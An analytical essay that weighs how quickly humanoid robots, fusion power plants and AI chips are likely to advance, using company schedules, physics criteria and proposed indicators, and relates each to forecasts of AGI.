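Tesla has already delayed deliveries of its Optimus robot to outside customers. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, says that the humanoids of the Chinese carmaker XPeng and the American company Boston Dynamics face the same problems. Sales figures from other makers also need careful interpretation. China's Unitree has sold many humanoids to universities and research laboratories, which buy them for experiments rather than to replace workers. 1X, which began taking orders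 for a home robot in October 2025, planned to have remote operators guide it through chores it hadn't learned.

Figure, an American start-up, wants to build one humanoid that can do millions of tasks instead of a separate machine for each. Brooks, who is sceptical of such plans, wrote in January that companies promising general-purpose humanoids had not shown them doing practical work, and that people remotely controlled the robots in every live demonstration of handling objects. He also quotes the head of a humanoid company who expected the robots to be in 10% of American homes by 2030. That is about 13 million robots, which would take a factory making 20,000 a week more than 12 years to build.

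Some people in the industry agree with him. Pras Velagapudi, the chief technology officer of Agility Robotics, told *The Wall Street Journal* in December 2025 that his company was still working out how to make a humanoid "that does useful work".

Brooks has a commercial interest in the argument, because his company Robust.AI sells wheeled warehouse robots. But his earlier company, Rethink Robotics, delivered thousands of robots with human-like upper bodies to factories between 2012 and 2018. A factory in Oregon shut one down in late 2025 after it had run for 35,236 hours, the equivalent of four years without a break. It had no legs or human-like hands, but no maker of walking humanoids has publicly demonstrated the same durability.

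### How a robot learns to move

Many robot developers now use vision-language-action models, which extend the methods behind chatbots to movement. They usually start with a model already trained on images and text, so that it can connect the words "blue cup" with a blue cup on a table. The model receives camera images, a written or spoken instruction and the current positions of the robot's joints. It converts all three into lists of numbers, combines them, and calculates a short series of movements, perhaps covering the next second. The robot carries out some or all of these movements, then repeats the process with new images.

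To train the model, people demonstrate a task, often by controlling the robot remotely. In the simplest version, the developer adjusts the model *f* to minimise the average of

(*a* − *f*(*o*, *l*, *s*))²

where *o* is the camera image, *l* the instruction, *s* the positions of the joints and *a* the movement the demonstrator made. This can go wrong when there are two good ways to do something. If half the demonstrators reach around the left of a bottle and half around the right, the average movement goes straight into the bottle. Newer models avoid this by learning the range of good movements and choosing one, instead of averaging them.

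Small errors also accumulate. If a robot's hand drifts two centimetres off course, the camera shows a view that may not appear in any demonstration, so the next movement is likely to be worse. Developers can collect examples of people correcting such mistakes, but that takes more time.

Demonstrations are scarce because somebody has to perform them. Benjie Holson, whom his colleague Brooks quotes in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, says developers typically record a 10-to-30-second activity hundreds of times. Three hundred recordings of 20 seconds come to only 100 minutes of one activity. Language models could learn from text that people had already written, and Tesla's cars collect data while their owners drive, but there is no comparable record of what hands feel and do.

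#### Tests in unfamiliar places

A robot that folds towels in its own laboratory may fail with a different table, lighting or towel. In April 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence reported that its model π0.5 could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that weren't in the training data, although it sometimes failed. The model performed better as the company trained it in more homes, which is good evidence that varied data helps a robot work in new places. But the robots had wheels and simple two-fingered grippers, so the test provides little evidence about walking or human-like hands.

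The evidence for humanoids is weaker. The report Lambert relays found that Optimus could not apply what it had learned to new situations. In October Musk promised that a video of Optimus doing tasks without preprogrammed motions would come within one or two months. Such a video would be better evidence than another scripted dance, but the company can choose its best attempt, so viewers won't learn how often the robot fails.

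By January, Brooks had seen no laboratory demonstration of a home robot that could get around a cluttered house and climb even a single step. Children of three or four can do both in a house they have never visited. He excluded small four-legged robots, which can climb stairs but do nothing useful in a home.

### Whether a robot can learn dexterity from video

Figure said in 2025 that it would train its robots on first-person video of people at work. Tesla's workers recorded similar videos with five cameras mounted on helmets and backpacks. Brooks argues that this is the wrong kind of data, because people handle objects partly by feeling pressure and slippage, which a camera doesn't record. Remote control doesn't solve the problem, because the operator feels little or no force and can do little with the robot's fingers except open and close them. Holson estimates that the resulting robots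 are accurate to about one to three centimetres, which is enough to fold a towel but not to fasten a button.

The case for relying on data is that similar objections have failed before. The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in 2019 that general methods with more computing power tend to beat methods that build in human knowledge. Speech recognition, image labelling and language models all improved greatly after developers let machines learn more for themselves. Brooks admits that the success of language models, which learned from text without any experience of the world, surprised him and most other researchers.

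He replies that these systems relied on human knowledge more than people think. Before giving sound to a speech recogniser, engineers divide it into short frames and frequency bands, using methods that telephone engineers developed by studying what listeners need to hear. A robot that learns from video has no equivalent for touch, because video doesn't record touch.

This reply is convincing for robots that learn only from video, but less so for robots that also practise. According to 易, Tesla plans to combine video and demonstrations with reinforcement learning, in which a robot tries a task repeatedly and learns from the results. A robot that crushes an egg gets information that no video could give it. Ten thousand robots practising ten hours a day would produce 100,000 hours of experience daily, and the amount of data might then stop being the main constraint. However, Tesla's robot hands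 reportedly break, and the robots would need hands that can survive the practice and sense what went wrong.

The progress of self-driving cars only partly supports the optimists, because a robot hand has to touch things to be useful, while a car should touch only the road. Cameras and similar sensors can therefore supply most of the information a car needs. Brooks thinks current training treats robots like video game characters. He similarly distinguishes machines that only respond to their surroundings from those that also have to manage forces through their bodies.

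Developers could help settle the dispute by training two robots on the same tasks, identical except that only one has touch sensors, and seeing whether extra data lets the other perform as well. Holson's list of challenges would make a good test. It includes hanging up a dress shirt that has a sleeve inside out and fastening at least one button, and cleaning peanut butter off the robot's own hand. If a robot trained only on video could do both reliably, Brooks would be wrong about the need for touch.

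Brooks has predicted that the dexterity of robots in use will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036. "Pathetic" is too vague to grade, but in 2018 he also predicted that dexterous robot hands would become generally available between 2030 and 2040. The greatest progress since then has been in suction grippers, which are now much better at picking objects from a jumbled pile. Specialised tools like these could automate a lot of work without a human-like hand.

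### Walking robots near people

Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot (Edwards, 2025, *Why iRobot’s founder won’t go within 10 feet of today’s walking robots*). The danger increases quickly with size, because a robot twice as tall, with the same proportions and materials, weighs eight times as much and hits the ground with about 16 times the energy if it falls. Several companies are making lighter robots, but these can't carry heavy loads or support an elderly person getting out of bed, one of the main jobs people want humanoids to do.

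An industrial robot's emergency stop button cuts power to its motors, but a walking robot that loses power may fall on someone. Rethink Robotics solved a similar problem for robot arms with a circuit that used current from the unpowered motors to slow the arms' fall. Brooks thinks that a comparable solution for walking robots may be possible, but that somebody still has to invent it. Wheels would avoid much of the problem, and he expects many future "humanoids" to have them.

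### Altman's prediction for 2027

On a weak reading, Altman's prediction that 2027 "may see" robots doing tasks in the real world was already true when he made it. On a strong reading, it requires that customers be able to buy a general-purpose robot that works reliably in unfamiliar buildings without teleoperation. Tesla expects its first deliveries to outside customers around the end of 2027, so a delay of a few weeks would move them into 2028. If the deliveries overran by the same ratio as Tesla's first driverless taxis, the 14-month wait would become about four years, ending in late 2030. One product's delay is a poor basis for a forecast, but Musk's record gives no reason to expect Tesla to be early.

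Another company could succeed first, perhaps with a robot on wheels, but the strong version probably has less than a 10% chance of coming true by the end of 2027. Brooks predicted in 2018 that a robot able to get around almost any American home would go on sale no earlier than 2030 and become affordable no earlier than 2035.

An intermediate outcome is much more likely in 2027. A few companies could pay for humanoids that repeat a handful of tasks in factories the robots' makers have prepared. Altman could reasonably claim that as a success, because he said only that robots "may" arrive. It would show that humanoids can do some paid work, but not that they can do most human jobs.

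### Indicators for robots

Whether a robot is worth buying depends on how fast it works and how much help it needs. For example, a robot that costs $30,000, lasts three years and needs $10,000 of maintenance a year would cost $5 an hour if it worked 4,000 hours a year. If it took three hours to do what a person does in one, that work would cost $15, less than a worker paid $25 an hour. But if every four robots needed a remote operator, also paid $25 an hour, each robot would cost another $6.25 an hour. The same work would then cost $33.75, more than the worker.

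The thresholds below are meant for humanoids and other general-purpose robots. Waymo's rate of remote assistance, included for comparison, is based on an assumed average speed of 15 miles an hour.

| Indicator | Latest position | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Paid hours without teleoperation | Tesla has disclosed none | 1 million robot-hours in a year, for outside customers |
| Human interventions | Waymo's cars stop for remote help about once every 14 hours | Fewer than one per eight-hour shift |
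| Success in unseen places | Optimus reportedly can't generalise | 95% across 20 tasks in 50 buildings that outsiders choose |
| Repeat orders | Tesla has disclosed no orders | Half of the first customers buy more within a year, at full price |
| Cost per task | Tesla has announced no price | Below a worker's cost, including repairs and remote help |
| Safety approval | Makers were still working on safety standards in December 2025 | Permission for a full-size walking robot to work beside people without a barrier |

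Five hundred robots working 2,000 hours each would reach a million hours. Tesla could probably build that many in two weeks at the rate reported in September, so a failure to reach the threshold would point to limits in the robots' abilities rather than a shortage of factories. Work in a maker's own plants shouldn't count, because the maker can keep using a robot that no independent customer would pay for. First orders are also weak evidence, since companies buy new machines to experiment or to attract publicity. Repeat orders after a year of use are better evidence, because those customers know more about the robots than anyone watching a demonstration.

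## Fusion power

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as the sun does. Laboratories have produced fusion reactions for decades, but no device has yet generated more electricity than it consumed. Helion, a start-up in Washington State, has a contract to supply Microsoft with electricity from 2028, and several competitors promise plants in the 2030s. Helion probably won't deliver useful electricity to the grid by 2028, but forecasts of AGI in the next few years don't depend on its success.

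### Why AI leaders talk about fusion

The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that the world's data centres had used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024 and would use about 945 in 2030. The Spokesman-Review's *Microsoft AI demands more power. Can a WA fusion company supply it?* reports that a Microsoft campus in Malaga, Washington, could use as much electricity as a medium-sized city. Helion is building its first power plant, Orion, a couple of miles away.

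In a podcast interview, Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, Altman said he considers energy the binding constraint on building chips. His essay *The Gentle Singularity* describes intelligence and energy as "ideas, and the ability to make ideas happen". Faster, Please!'s *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* notes that he also expects the cost of intelligence to fall towards the cost of electricity. Cheap power would therefore make AI cheaper.

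Altman has a financial interest in fusion too. He has backed Helion since 2015 and provided $375 million in 2021, according to TRT World's *Microsoft signs energy deal with nuclear fusion company Helion*. He chaired the company until 23 March 2026, stepping down as OpenAI explored buying power from it (Observer's *Sam Altman Resets OpenAI and Personal Priorities Ahead of High-Stakes IPO*, 2026). He kept his stake and said he would stay out of the negotiations.

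Outlook Business' *Sam Altman Steps Down from Helion Energy Board* reports that the talks between OpenAI and Helion covered 5 gigawatts by 2030 and 50 gigawatts by 2035. Helion's Orion plant is planned to produce 50 megawatts, so OpenAI would need 100 plants of that size by 2030 and 1,000 by 2035. Even if Orion opened on time, Helion would have about two years to build the other 99 plants needed by 2030.

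Altman therefore profits if investors believe both that AI will need enormous amounts of power and that Helion can supply it. But he first invested in Helion seven years before ChatGPT came out, so he was interested in fusion before he needed power for ChatGPT.

### What a reactor has to achieve

Atomic nuclei repel each other because they carry a positive charge. For them to fuse, the fuel has to be hot enough that they collide at high speed and dense enough that they collide often. It also has to hold its heat long enough for the reactions to release at least as much energy as was used to heat it. Most designs use deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Each reaction produces a neutron, which carries away about 80% of the energy, and a helium nucleus, which can stay in the fuel and heat it.

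If radiation losses are ignored, the fuel keeps itself hot when

*n*τ ≥ 12*T* / (⟨σ*v*⟩*E*)

where *n* is the density of the fuel, τ the time it holds its heat, *T* its temperature in units of energy, *E* the energy of the helium nucleus, and ⟨σ*v*⟩ a measure of how readily nuclei fuse at that temperature. This is one form of the Lawson criterion, the standard measure of progress in fusion.

Designers can trade density for time. Lasers crush a fuel capsule for less than a billionth of a second, while magnets hold a gas far thinner than air for a second or more. But *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) emphasises that neither density nor time can make up for fuel that is too cold. An experiment at Sandia National Laboratories achieved a high product of temperature, density and time, but its fuel reached only about 30 million °C, compared with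 the roughly 116 to 350 million °C that magnetic devices need.

Fuel can also lose its heat too quickly. In an experiment by the Canadian company General Fusion, explosives compressed the fuel to nearly 200 times its original density, which should have heated it strongly. The compression took 139 microseconds, but the electrons lost their heat in about 50, and the temperature hardly rose.

#### Fusion gain and the electricity bill

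Fusion gain, or *Q*, is the fusion energy released divided by the energy delivered to the fuel. Only the National Ignition Facility (NIF), a laser laboratory in California, has achieved a gain above 1. It first did so on 5 December 2022 and had raised its record to 4.13 by April 2025.

| | December 2022 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fusion energy released | 3.15 megajoules | 8.6 megajoules |
| Laser energy delivered | 2.05 megajoules | 2.08 megajoules |
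| Gain | 1.54 | 4.13 |
| Electricity the lasers drew | About 300 megajoules | About 300 megajoules |
| Fusion energy ÷ electricity | About 1% | About 3% |

The 2025 shot returned four times the laser energy, but only about 3% of the electricity. A power plant would lose more energy when it turned the heat into electricity. To break even, a laser plant needs

gain × laser efficiency × generating efficiency > 1

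NIF's lasers deliver about 0.7% of the electricity they draw. With a generator that is 40% efficient, NIF would need a gain of about 360 to produce as much electricity as its lasers use. This is an unfair test of laser fusion, because NIF is mainly used for nuclear weapons research and newer lasers waste much less power. With lasers that are 10% efficient, the required gain falls to 25, about six times the record. A power plant would also have to fire its lasers several times a second, whereas NIF had exceeded a gain of 1 only eight times by April 2025.

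Magnetic devices have never reached a gain of 1. The Joint European Torus (JET) in England came closest in 1997, with about 0.67. In 2023 it released 69 megajoules in one experiment, eight times as much as NIF's best shot, but at a gain of 0.37.

A high gain is not enough to make a fusion device a power plant. *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021) describes the Lawson criterion as only one of many equally important factors in whether a design becomes commercially viable. The plant must also produce net electricity, meaning that it generates more than the whole site consumes.

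### Whether fusion is always thirty years away

| Date | Speaker | Claim | Implied date | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | Homi Bhabha, physicist | A method of controlling fusion | 1975 | 20 years |
| 1976 | US government planners | A demonstration plant | 1998 | 22 years |
| 1980 | US Congress | A demonstration plant | About 2000 | 20 years |
| 2003 | US government advisers | A demonstration plant | About 2038 | 35 years |
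| 2023 | Helion | A plant supplying Microsoft | 2028 | 5 years |
| 2026 | Commonwealth Fusion Systems | Electricity on the grid | Early 2030s | Roughly 5 years |

The old joke that fusion is always thirty years away is roughly right about the delays, but the predicted wait has varied. In these prominent examples, it was about 20 years until 1980 and had grown to 35 by 2003. Private companies have since predicted waits of five to ten years. Bhabha's claim was weaker than the others because he predicted a method of controlling fusion, not a power plant.

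The 1976 plan set out five levels of spending, under which a demonstration plant would start in 1990, 1993, 1998, 2005 or never. American spending later fell below even the "never" level, so it would be unfair to count 1998, the date for the middle level, as an ordinary miss.

Underfunding probably explains why the United States never built a demonstration plant on that schedule, but the plant might not have worked even with enough money. NIF had the money to pursue ignition by the end of September 2012 but reached it ten years late, because its capsules didn't implode as well as the simulations predicted. More money in the 1980s might have exposed similar problems sooner without solving them.

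ITER, a magnetic fusion device that seven international partners are building in southern France, has had plenty of money, and its delays have had causes other than funding. It is designed to reach a gain of 10 but won't generate electricity.

| Schedule set in | First operation | Deuterium–tritium fuel | Wait for first operation | Main reasons for the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2016 | – | 10 years | – |
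| 2010 | 2019 | 2027 | 9 years | Design changes and an unrealistic construction plan |
| 2016 | 2025 | 2035 | 9 years | Late parts and weak central management |
| 2024 | 2034 | 2039 | 10 years | The pandemic, defective parts and a redesigned inner wall |

Each new schedule has put ITER's start nine or ten years away. The 2024 plan's start date of 2034 isn't strictly comparable with the earlier dates, because the plan drops a brief low-power test and begins with a more complete machine. But the wait for deuterium–tritium fuel also barely shrank, from 17 years in 2010 to 15 in 2024. The delays came mostly from problems with design, manufacturing and management, which a smaller machine under one company's control could partly avoid.

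### Private schedules in late 2026

| Company | Next milestone | First power plant | Best evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth Fusion Systems | Switch on SPARC in 2027 | ARC, early 2030s | Peer-reviewed simulations |
| Helion | Electricity from Polaris, already overdue | Orion, "initial operations" in 2028 | Its own temperature and fusion measurements |
| Pacific Fusion | "Net facility gain" by 2030 | No firm date | Construction has begun |
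| General Fusion | About 116 million °C | Around 2035 | Peer-reviewed results from an older machine, and a new paper submitted for review |

#### Commonwealth Fusion Systems

Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) is building SPARC, a fusion device in Massachusetts whose unusually strong superconducting magnets allow it to be small. When the company raised $1.8 billion in 2021, it expected SPARC to reach net fusion energy by 2025. In January 2026 its marketing chief, Joe Paluska, said that SPARC was about 70% complete and would switch on in 2027, so fusion was "two years away" rather than thirty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The 'Power Move'* (2026). But the joke that fusion is always thirty years away is about power plants, and SPARC will not generate electricity.

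Power Magazine's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion* reports that SPARC was about 80% complete by the end of July, but that chief executive Bob Mumgaard had no update on the completion date. At a rate of ten percentage points every seven months, assembly would finish around September 2027. That leaves little time to fix problems if SPARC is to start that year, and reaching high gain would take longer. In *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026), the company expects SPARC to be the next machine after NIF to exceed a gain of 1. That seems plausible, but it may not happen on time.

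The evidence for ARC, the power plant planned for Virginia, is easier to scrutinize than most. Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026) announced five peer-reviewed papers by 58 scientists, most from universities. In the papers' simulations, ARC produces 1.1 gigawatts of fusion power, which yields 400 megawatts of net electricity. Reviewers could check the calculations, but according to the papers, some of the physics still has to be tested in SPARC. Google has agreed to buy half the power.

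#### How Helion's machine is supposed to work

Helion fires two rings of hot fuel at each other and squeezes them with magnets. As the fuel fuses, it expands and pushes back on the magnetic field, which drives an electric current into capacitors without a steam turbine. Scientific American's *Helion Energy wants to build fusion power on a start-up timeline* reports Helion's claim that it can recover electricity at more than 95% efficiency. An outside physicist agreed that this recovery, if it works, would lower the gain Helion needs.

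If each pulse starts with 100 units of energy and Helion recovers 95% of all the energy, including what fusion adds, fusion has to add only slightly more than five units to break even. Helion could therefore produce net electricity with a gain well below 1. But the design would be very sensitive to losses. If fusion adds 18 units, a 5% loss leaves a surplus of about 12 units, a 10% loss leaves about six, and a 16% loss leaves none.

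Helion estimates that 5% to 10% of the electricity passing through its power electronics is now lost, according to *Helion получила $175 млн на полупроводники* (2026). Its chief executive, David Kirtley, says that halving the losses could double a plant's output. In October the US Commerce Department signed a letter of intent to give Helion up to $175 million for better components in return for a stake in the company (OKDIARIO, *Hasta 175 millones de dólares para fabricar chips en casa*). Kirtley says the components won't be ready for the company's Orion plant.

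Helion (2026) announced in February that Polaris, its seventh prototype, had reached 150 million °C and produced "measurable" deuterium–tritium fusion. Polaris can store more than 50 megajoules. At 95% energy recovery, a full pulse would need at least 2.6 megajoules of fusion energy to break even, almost as much as NIF's first ignition shot released, and "measurable" fusion could be far less than that. Helion says commercial operation needs 250 to 300 million °C.

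#### The dispute over Helion's physics

Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, describes two papers from 2026 that question whether Helion's approach can work at all. The French physicist Timothée Nicolas calculated that a machine like Polaris probably couldn't release enough fusion energy to cover its losses. He told Neuhauser that Helion's assumptions seemed "wrong by orders of magnitude", though he called himself a pessimist about all fusion companies. Karl Lackner, a German physicist, found that the fuel's nuclei probably won't stay much hotter than its electrons in a power plant. Helion needs this temperature difference because hot electrons radiate energy away.

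Helion replies that it recovers electricity much more efficiently than older estimates assume, and that each pulse ends before the nuclei cool. Measurements from Polaris could settle much of this argument, but Helion shares less of its research than its competitors do. According to Shanahan (2026), *US company gets approval to build the world’s first fusion power plant*, Helion had still not published a peer-reviewed paper demonstrating how its reactor works in June 2026. By contrast, the peer-reviewed results that Wurzel and Hsu added in 2025 include experiments by four other private companies.

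#### What Helion now promises for 2028

Helion has a poor record of predicting its progress. Kirtley told *The Wall Street Journal* in 2014 that he hoped for net energy gain within three years. Later reports put net gain two years away in 2015, a couple of years away in 2016 and less than three years away in 2018. SNS's *Profile on: Helion* (2025) takes these quotations from a critic's list on Reddit, so they may be selective. In 2021 Helion expected Polaris to demonstrate net electricity as soon as 2024, again about three years away. It has since reduced that goal to "demonstrating electricity from fusion", which Polaris could meet while consuming far more electricity than it produced.

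Helion's promise to Microsoft has also become vaguer. In 2023 Helion said Orion would be online by 2028 and produce at least 50 megawatts after a one-year ramp-up. It now says on its website only that Orion will "begin initial operations in 2028", and a Helion director said in the summer that "in no universe" would it reach 50 megawatts that year. Reaching full power in 2029 would still fit the original plan. The more important change is that the website no longer includes a prediction of any electricity by 2028.

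The same director said the contract requires Orion to be connected to the grid and operating by the end of 2028. Neuhauser could not establish whether Orion must also supply electricity. A plant could be connected, run for a few hours and draw more power from the grid than it sent back. Kirtley's target is stricter. He told Fortune (2026) in February that Helion was on schedule for "first electrons to the grid in 2028", though it had not yet begun assembling Orion's reactor.

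A week after Neuhauser's article, Helion added $35 million to its latest funding round, bringing the total to $500 million (Stiffler, 2026, *Helion funding round grows to $500M amid uncertainty*). Investors seem undeterred, and may be betting on later plants rather than on 2028.

#### Pacific Fusion and General Fusion

Pacific Fusion, which broke ground in New Mexico in August, plans to crush fuel capsules with huge electrical pulses. Green Prophet's *A billion dollar bet on Pacific Fusion's New Mexico campus* (2026) defines "net facility gain" as releasing more fusion energy than the machine stores. This is a much stricter test than NIF's, because it counts energy lost on the way to the fuel. Net facility gain still isn't net electricity, since a generator would turn perhaps 40% of the heat into power.

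General Fusion (2026) reported in October that its new machine had heated electrons to 12.6 million °C by compression, which its earlier experiment had failed to do. The UK's national fusion laboratory co-authored the paper. The company's next target is a temperature about nine times higher.

Alain Bécoulet, ITER's chief scientist, says no fusion plant will connect to a grid in the next five to ten years, according to Antena 3's *Miliarde de dolari pentru a prinde „Soarele într-o sticlă”*, which relays a *Financial Times* report. He works for a public project that is behind schedule and competes with fusion companies for attention, but he also knows how long such machines take to build.

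### Indicators for fusion

The table follows the usual order for a magnetic plant that burns deuterium and tritium.

| Indicator | Latest position | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Gain above 1 in a magnetic device | Record of about 0.67 (JET, 1997) | A peer-reviewed result above 1 |
| Repeated operation | Eight NIF shots above 1 by April 2025 | 10,000 pulses in a day, or an hour of continuous fusion, at the planned power |
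| Net electricity | None | More electricity out than the whole plant uses, over 24 hours |
| Fuel breeding | No machine makes its own supply | As much new fuel as the plant burns |
| Component life | No test at power-plant conditions | A year of operation without an unplanned replacement of major parts |
| Licence | Helion has state licences for Orion | Permission to run at full power |
| Power sold | Contracts only | A year of metered sales |

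Fuel is a bigger obstacle than most company announcements suggest. ARC would burn about 60 kilograms of tritium a year at full power, roughly twice the world's civilian stock, so it will have to make its own by surrounding the reactor with lithium, which produces tritium when neutrons hit it. Helion wants to burn deuterium and helium-3 instead. Helium-3 is also extremely scarce, and Nuclear Engineering International's *Helion advances fusion energy program* notes that Helion intends to produce it in Polaris.

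It is hard to test quickly how long components will last, because neutrons weaken metal gradually and a machine that pulses once a second has to survive more than 31 million pulses a year. So a design can produce net electricity for a day and still cost too much to repair.

Helion could take some of these steps in a different order. It may not need a gain above 1, and it obtained its main licences from Washington State in June 2026, before showing net electricity. American regulators treat fusion machines more like particle accelerators than conventional nuclear reactors, so the licences are evidence about Orion's safety but don't show whether it will work.

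Helion's 2028 target for Orion would be credible if Polaris produced net electricity. Outside scientists would need to measure it over thousands of consecutive pulses, preferably by mid-2027, so that Helion had time to finish Orion using what it learned. Without that result, the chance that Orion will send net electricity to the grid by the end of 2028 is probably below 5%. Helion is much more likely to announce "initial operations" by then.

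### Whether AGI forecasts need fusion

No forecast that puts AGI before 2030 depends on fusion. Running at full power for a whole year, Orion and ARC together would generate about four terawatt-hours, less than 1% of the growth in data-centre demand that the International Energy Agency expects between 2024 and 2030. AI companies will have to get nearly all their electricity from other sources during that time. Microsoft has said that it will bring its own power to the Malaga area even if fusion fails.

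Forecasts for the late 2030s could depend on fusion if they assume that computing power will keep growing quickly and that other sources of electricity won't keep up. Altman's prediction of "wildly abundant" energy comes closer to depending on fusion, but cheap solar power and batteries could also fulfill it.

AGI might help fusion more than fusion helps AGI. AI could improve reactor designs and fuel control, and let a company run many more simulations before building anything. The company would still have to manufacture the magnets and expose the reactor's materials to neutrons for years to learn how long they last.

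## AI chips

Chip makers have kept to their schedules better than the builders of robots or fusion machines. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all advanced AI chips, began producing its 2-nanometre chips on time in late 2025, and Nvidia's Rubin processors shipped on time in 2026. But better chips account for only about a quarter of the growth in the computing power used to train AI. The rest has come from using more chips and running them for longer, and neither can keep growing at the recent rate for many more years.

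### Moore's law and the forecasts that failed

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. He predicted that this would continue for at least ten years, and he was roughly right. In 1975 he revised the forecast to a doubling every two years. Intel's first microprocessor, from 1971, had about 2,300 transistors. Nvidia's Blackwell processor of 2024 has 208 billion across two pieces of silicon. That is 26.4 doublings in 53 years, or almost exactly one every two years.

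The industry helped make the forecast true. A new generation of chips needs machines, chemicals and measuring tools from dozens of companies, and a supplier that is ready two years before the others has wasted its money. From the 1990s the industry published shared roadmaps that listed what each part of the process had to achieve and by when, up to 15 years ahead. The roadmaps marked in red the requirements that nobody knew how to meet, so researchers could see what to work on. Chip makers also feared falling behind the published pace. AI laboratories have no comparable shared plan for AGI.

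The same industry was badly wrong about clock speeds. Around 2000 Intel expected its processors to reach 10 GHz within the decade. A chip's power consumption is roughly proportional to its clock frequency multiplied by the square of its voltage. For years engineers had lowered the voltage each time they shrank the transistors, which allowed a faster clock for the same power. By about 2004 small transistors leaked too much current for the voltage to keep falling, and Intel cancelled a 4 GHz processor because of the heat. The fastest desktop chips now run at about 6 GHz. Transistor counts kept doubling even after clock speeds stopped rising at their earlier rate.

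Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints very fine patterns on silicon, arrived more than a decade late. In the late 1990s its developers expected factories to use it by the mid-2000s, but volume production began only in 2018 and 2019. The machines make their light by hitting droplets of molten tin with a laser. The method worked in laboratories early on, but for years the light was too dim to process enough silicon per hour.

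Intel's 10-nanometre process was due around 2016 and reached volume production in 2019. Intel had tried to increase transistor density 2.7-fold in one generation. Without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, it had to print the finest layers in several passes, which left too many chips with defects. Intel had led the industry for decades, so its past record gave no reason to expect the delay.

### Where the gains in AI chips come from

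Shrinking transistors now improves chips less than the names of new processes suggest. TSMC's 2 nm process fits up to 20% more logic into the same area than its predecessor, or uses 25% to 30% less power at the same speed, according to Jacobs in *TSMC's 2nm N2 process officially enters volume production*. At 20% per generation, density would take almost four generations to double.

In 2023 William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, estimated that a single Nvidia chip had become 1,000 times as fast at running AI models in ten years. He attributed a factor of only 2.5 to smaller transistors. He attributed the rest to using less precise numbers (a factor of 16), instructions that do more arithmetic at once (12.5) and skipping zeros (2).

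The largest of these gains, which comes from using fewer bits for each number, is nearly used up. Halving the bits roughly doubles a chip's speed, and the usual formats have shrunk from 32 bits to eight or four. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* says there is little or no room to shrink them further.

Designers can also join several pieces of silicon in one package. This lets the package exceed the reticle limit, the largest area a lithography machine can expose at once. United Daily News' *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心* (2026) reports that TSMC already makes packages 5.5 times that size and plans to make ones 14 times that size in 2028, with room for 20 stacks of memory.

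Memory and the links between chips matter most when a model is answering questions. To produce each word or part of a word, the chip has to read from memory the parts of the model it is using. If those parts take up 200 gigabytes and the memory delivers eight terabytes a second, the chip can do this at most 40 times a second, however fast its arithmetic is. Serving many users at once lets them share each reading, and fast links let dozens of chips share the work. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a November 2026 estimate that takes memory and links into account. By that measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times.

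### Improvement per dollar and per watt

| Measure | Growth per year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Performance per dollar, chips bought from 2023 to 2025 | 49% | 1.7 years |
| Performance per dollar, chip generations since the early 2010s | About 32% | 2.5 years |
| Performance per watt, leading chips | About 40% | About 2 years |

The 49% figure comes from Epoch AI, which divides the combined performance of all the AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid for them, after inflation. The estimate's 90% confidence interval is 36% to 66%. Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell.

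This measure uses the peak speeds on specification sheets, which chips seldom reach in real work, and leaves out servers and buildings. It also adjusts for precision, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long does not count as an improvement.

The growth rate of energy efficiency is less certain. Epoch AI gives both 40% a year and a doubling time of 2.7 years, but at 40% a year efficiency would double in about two years. In the same overview, Epoch AI says that Nvidia's B200 (2024) does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 (2020), which is growth of 32% a year.

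Rental prices for AI chips, by contrast, have recently risen. Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that some customers renewing leases on Nvidia's older Hopper chips agreed to pay up to twice their original rate, and that rents for the newer Blackwell Ultra had risen more than 60% since its introduction. These figures come from Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, who has an interest in showing that the company's chips hold their value. But they illustrate that better technology doesn't make computing cheaper for renters when chips are scarce.

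### Why training compute can't keep growing fivefold

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the growth in computing power used to train frontier language models at five times a year since 2020. Dividing by the 1.49-fold improvement in chips per dollar leaves a factor of about 3.4, which has to come from spending more on hardware and using it for longer. Epoch AI finds that training runs have become 1.4 times as long each year, so the value of the chips in use must grow about 2.4 times:

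5 ≈ 1.49 (performance per dollar) × 1.4 (length of run) × 2.4 (value of chips)

This calculation is rough because the three rates cover different periods. A laboratory that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit training can also double its operations per dollar once, which would account for part of that year's growth. But an older breakdown gives similar results. For the period since 2018, Epoch AI attributes a factor of 1.41 a year to faster chips, 1.69 to more chips and 1.53 to longer runs.

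Runs can't keep getting longer, because a company that starts later can use better chips and methods. Suppose the combined efficiency of hardware and software grows at a continuous rate *g*. For a run that must finish on a fixed date, starting *T* years earlier gives more time but locks in older technology, so the useful result is proportional to

*T* × e^(−*gT*)

This is greatest when *T* = 1/*g*. Epoch AI assumes that software efficiency improves by a factor of 3 each year and hardware by a factor of 1.35, for a combined factor of about 4.05. Then *g* is about 1.4, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. On the current trend, frontier runs will reach that length around May 2027 (90% confidence interval: August 2025 to September 2029). Unless spending grows faster to compensate, training compute will then grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year instead of five.

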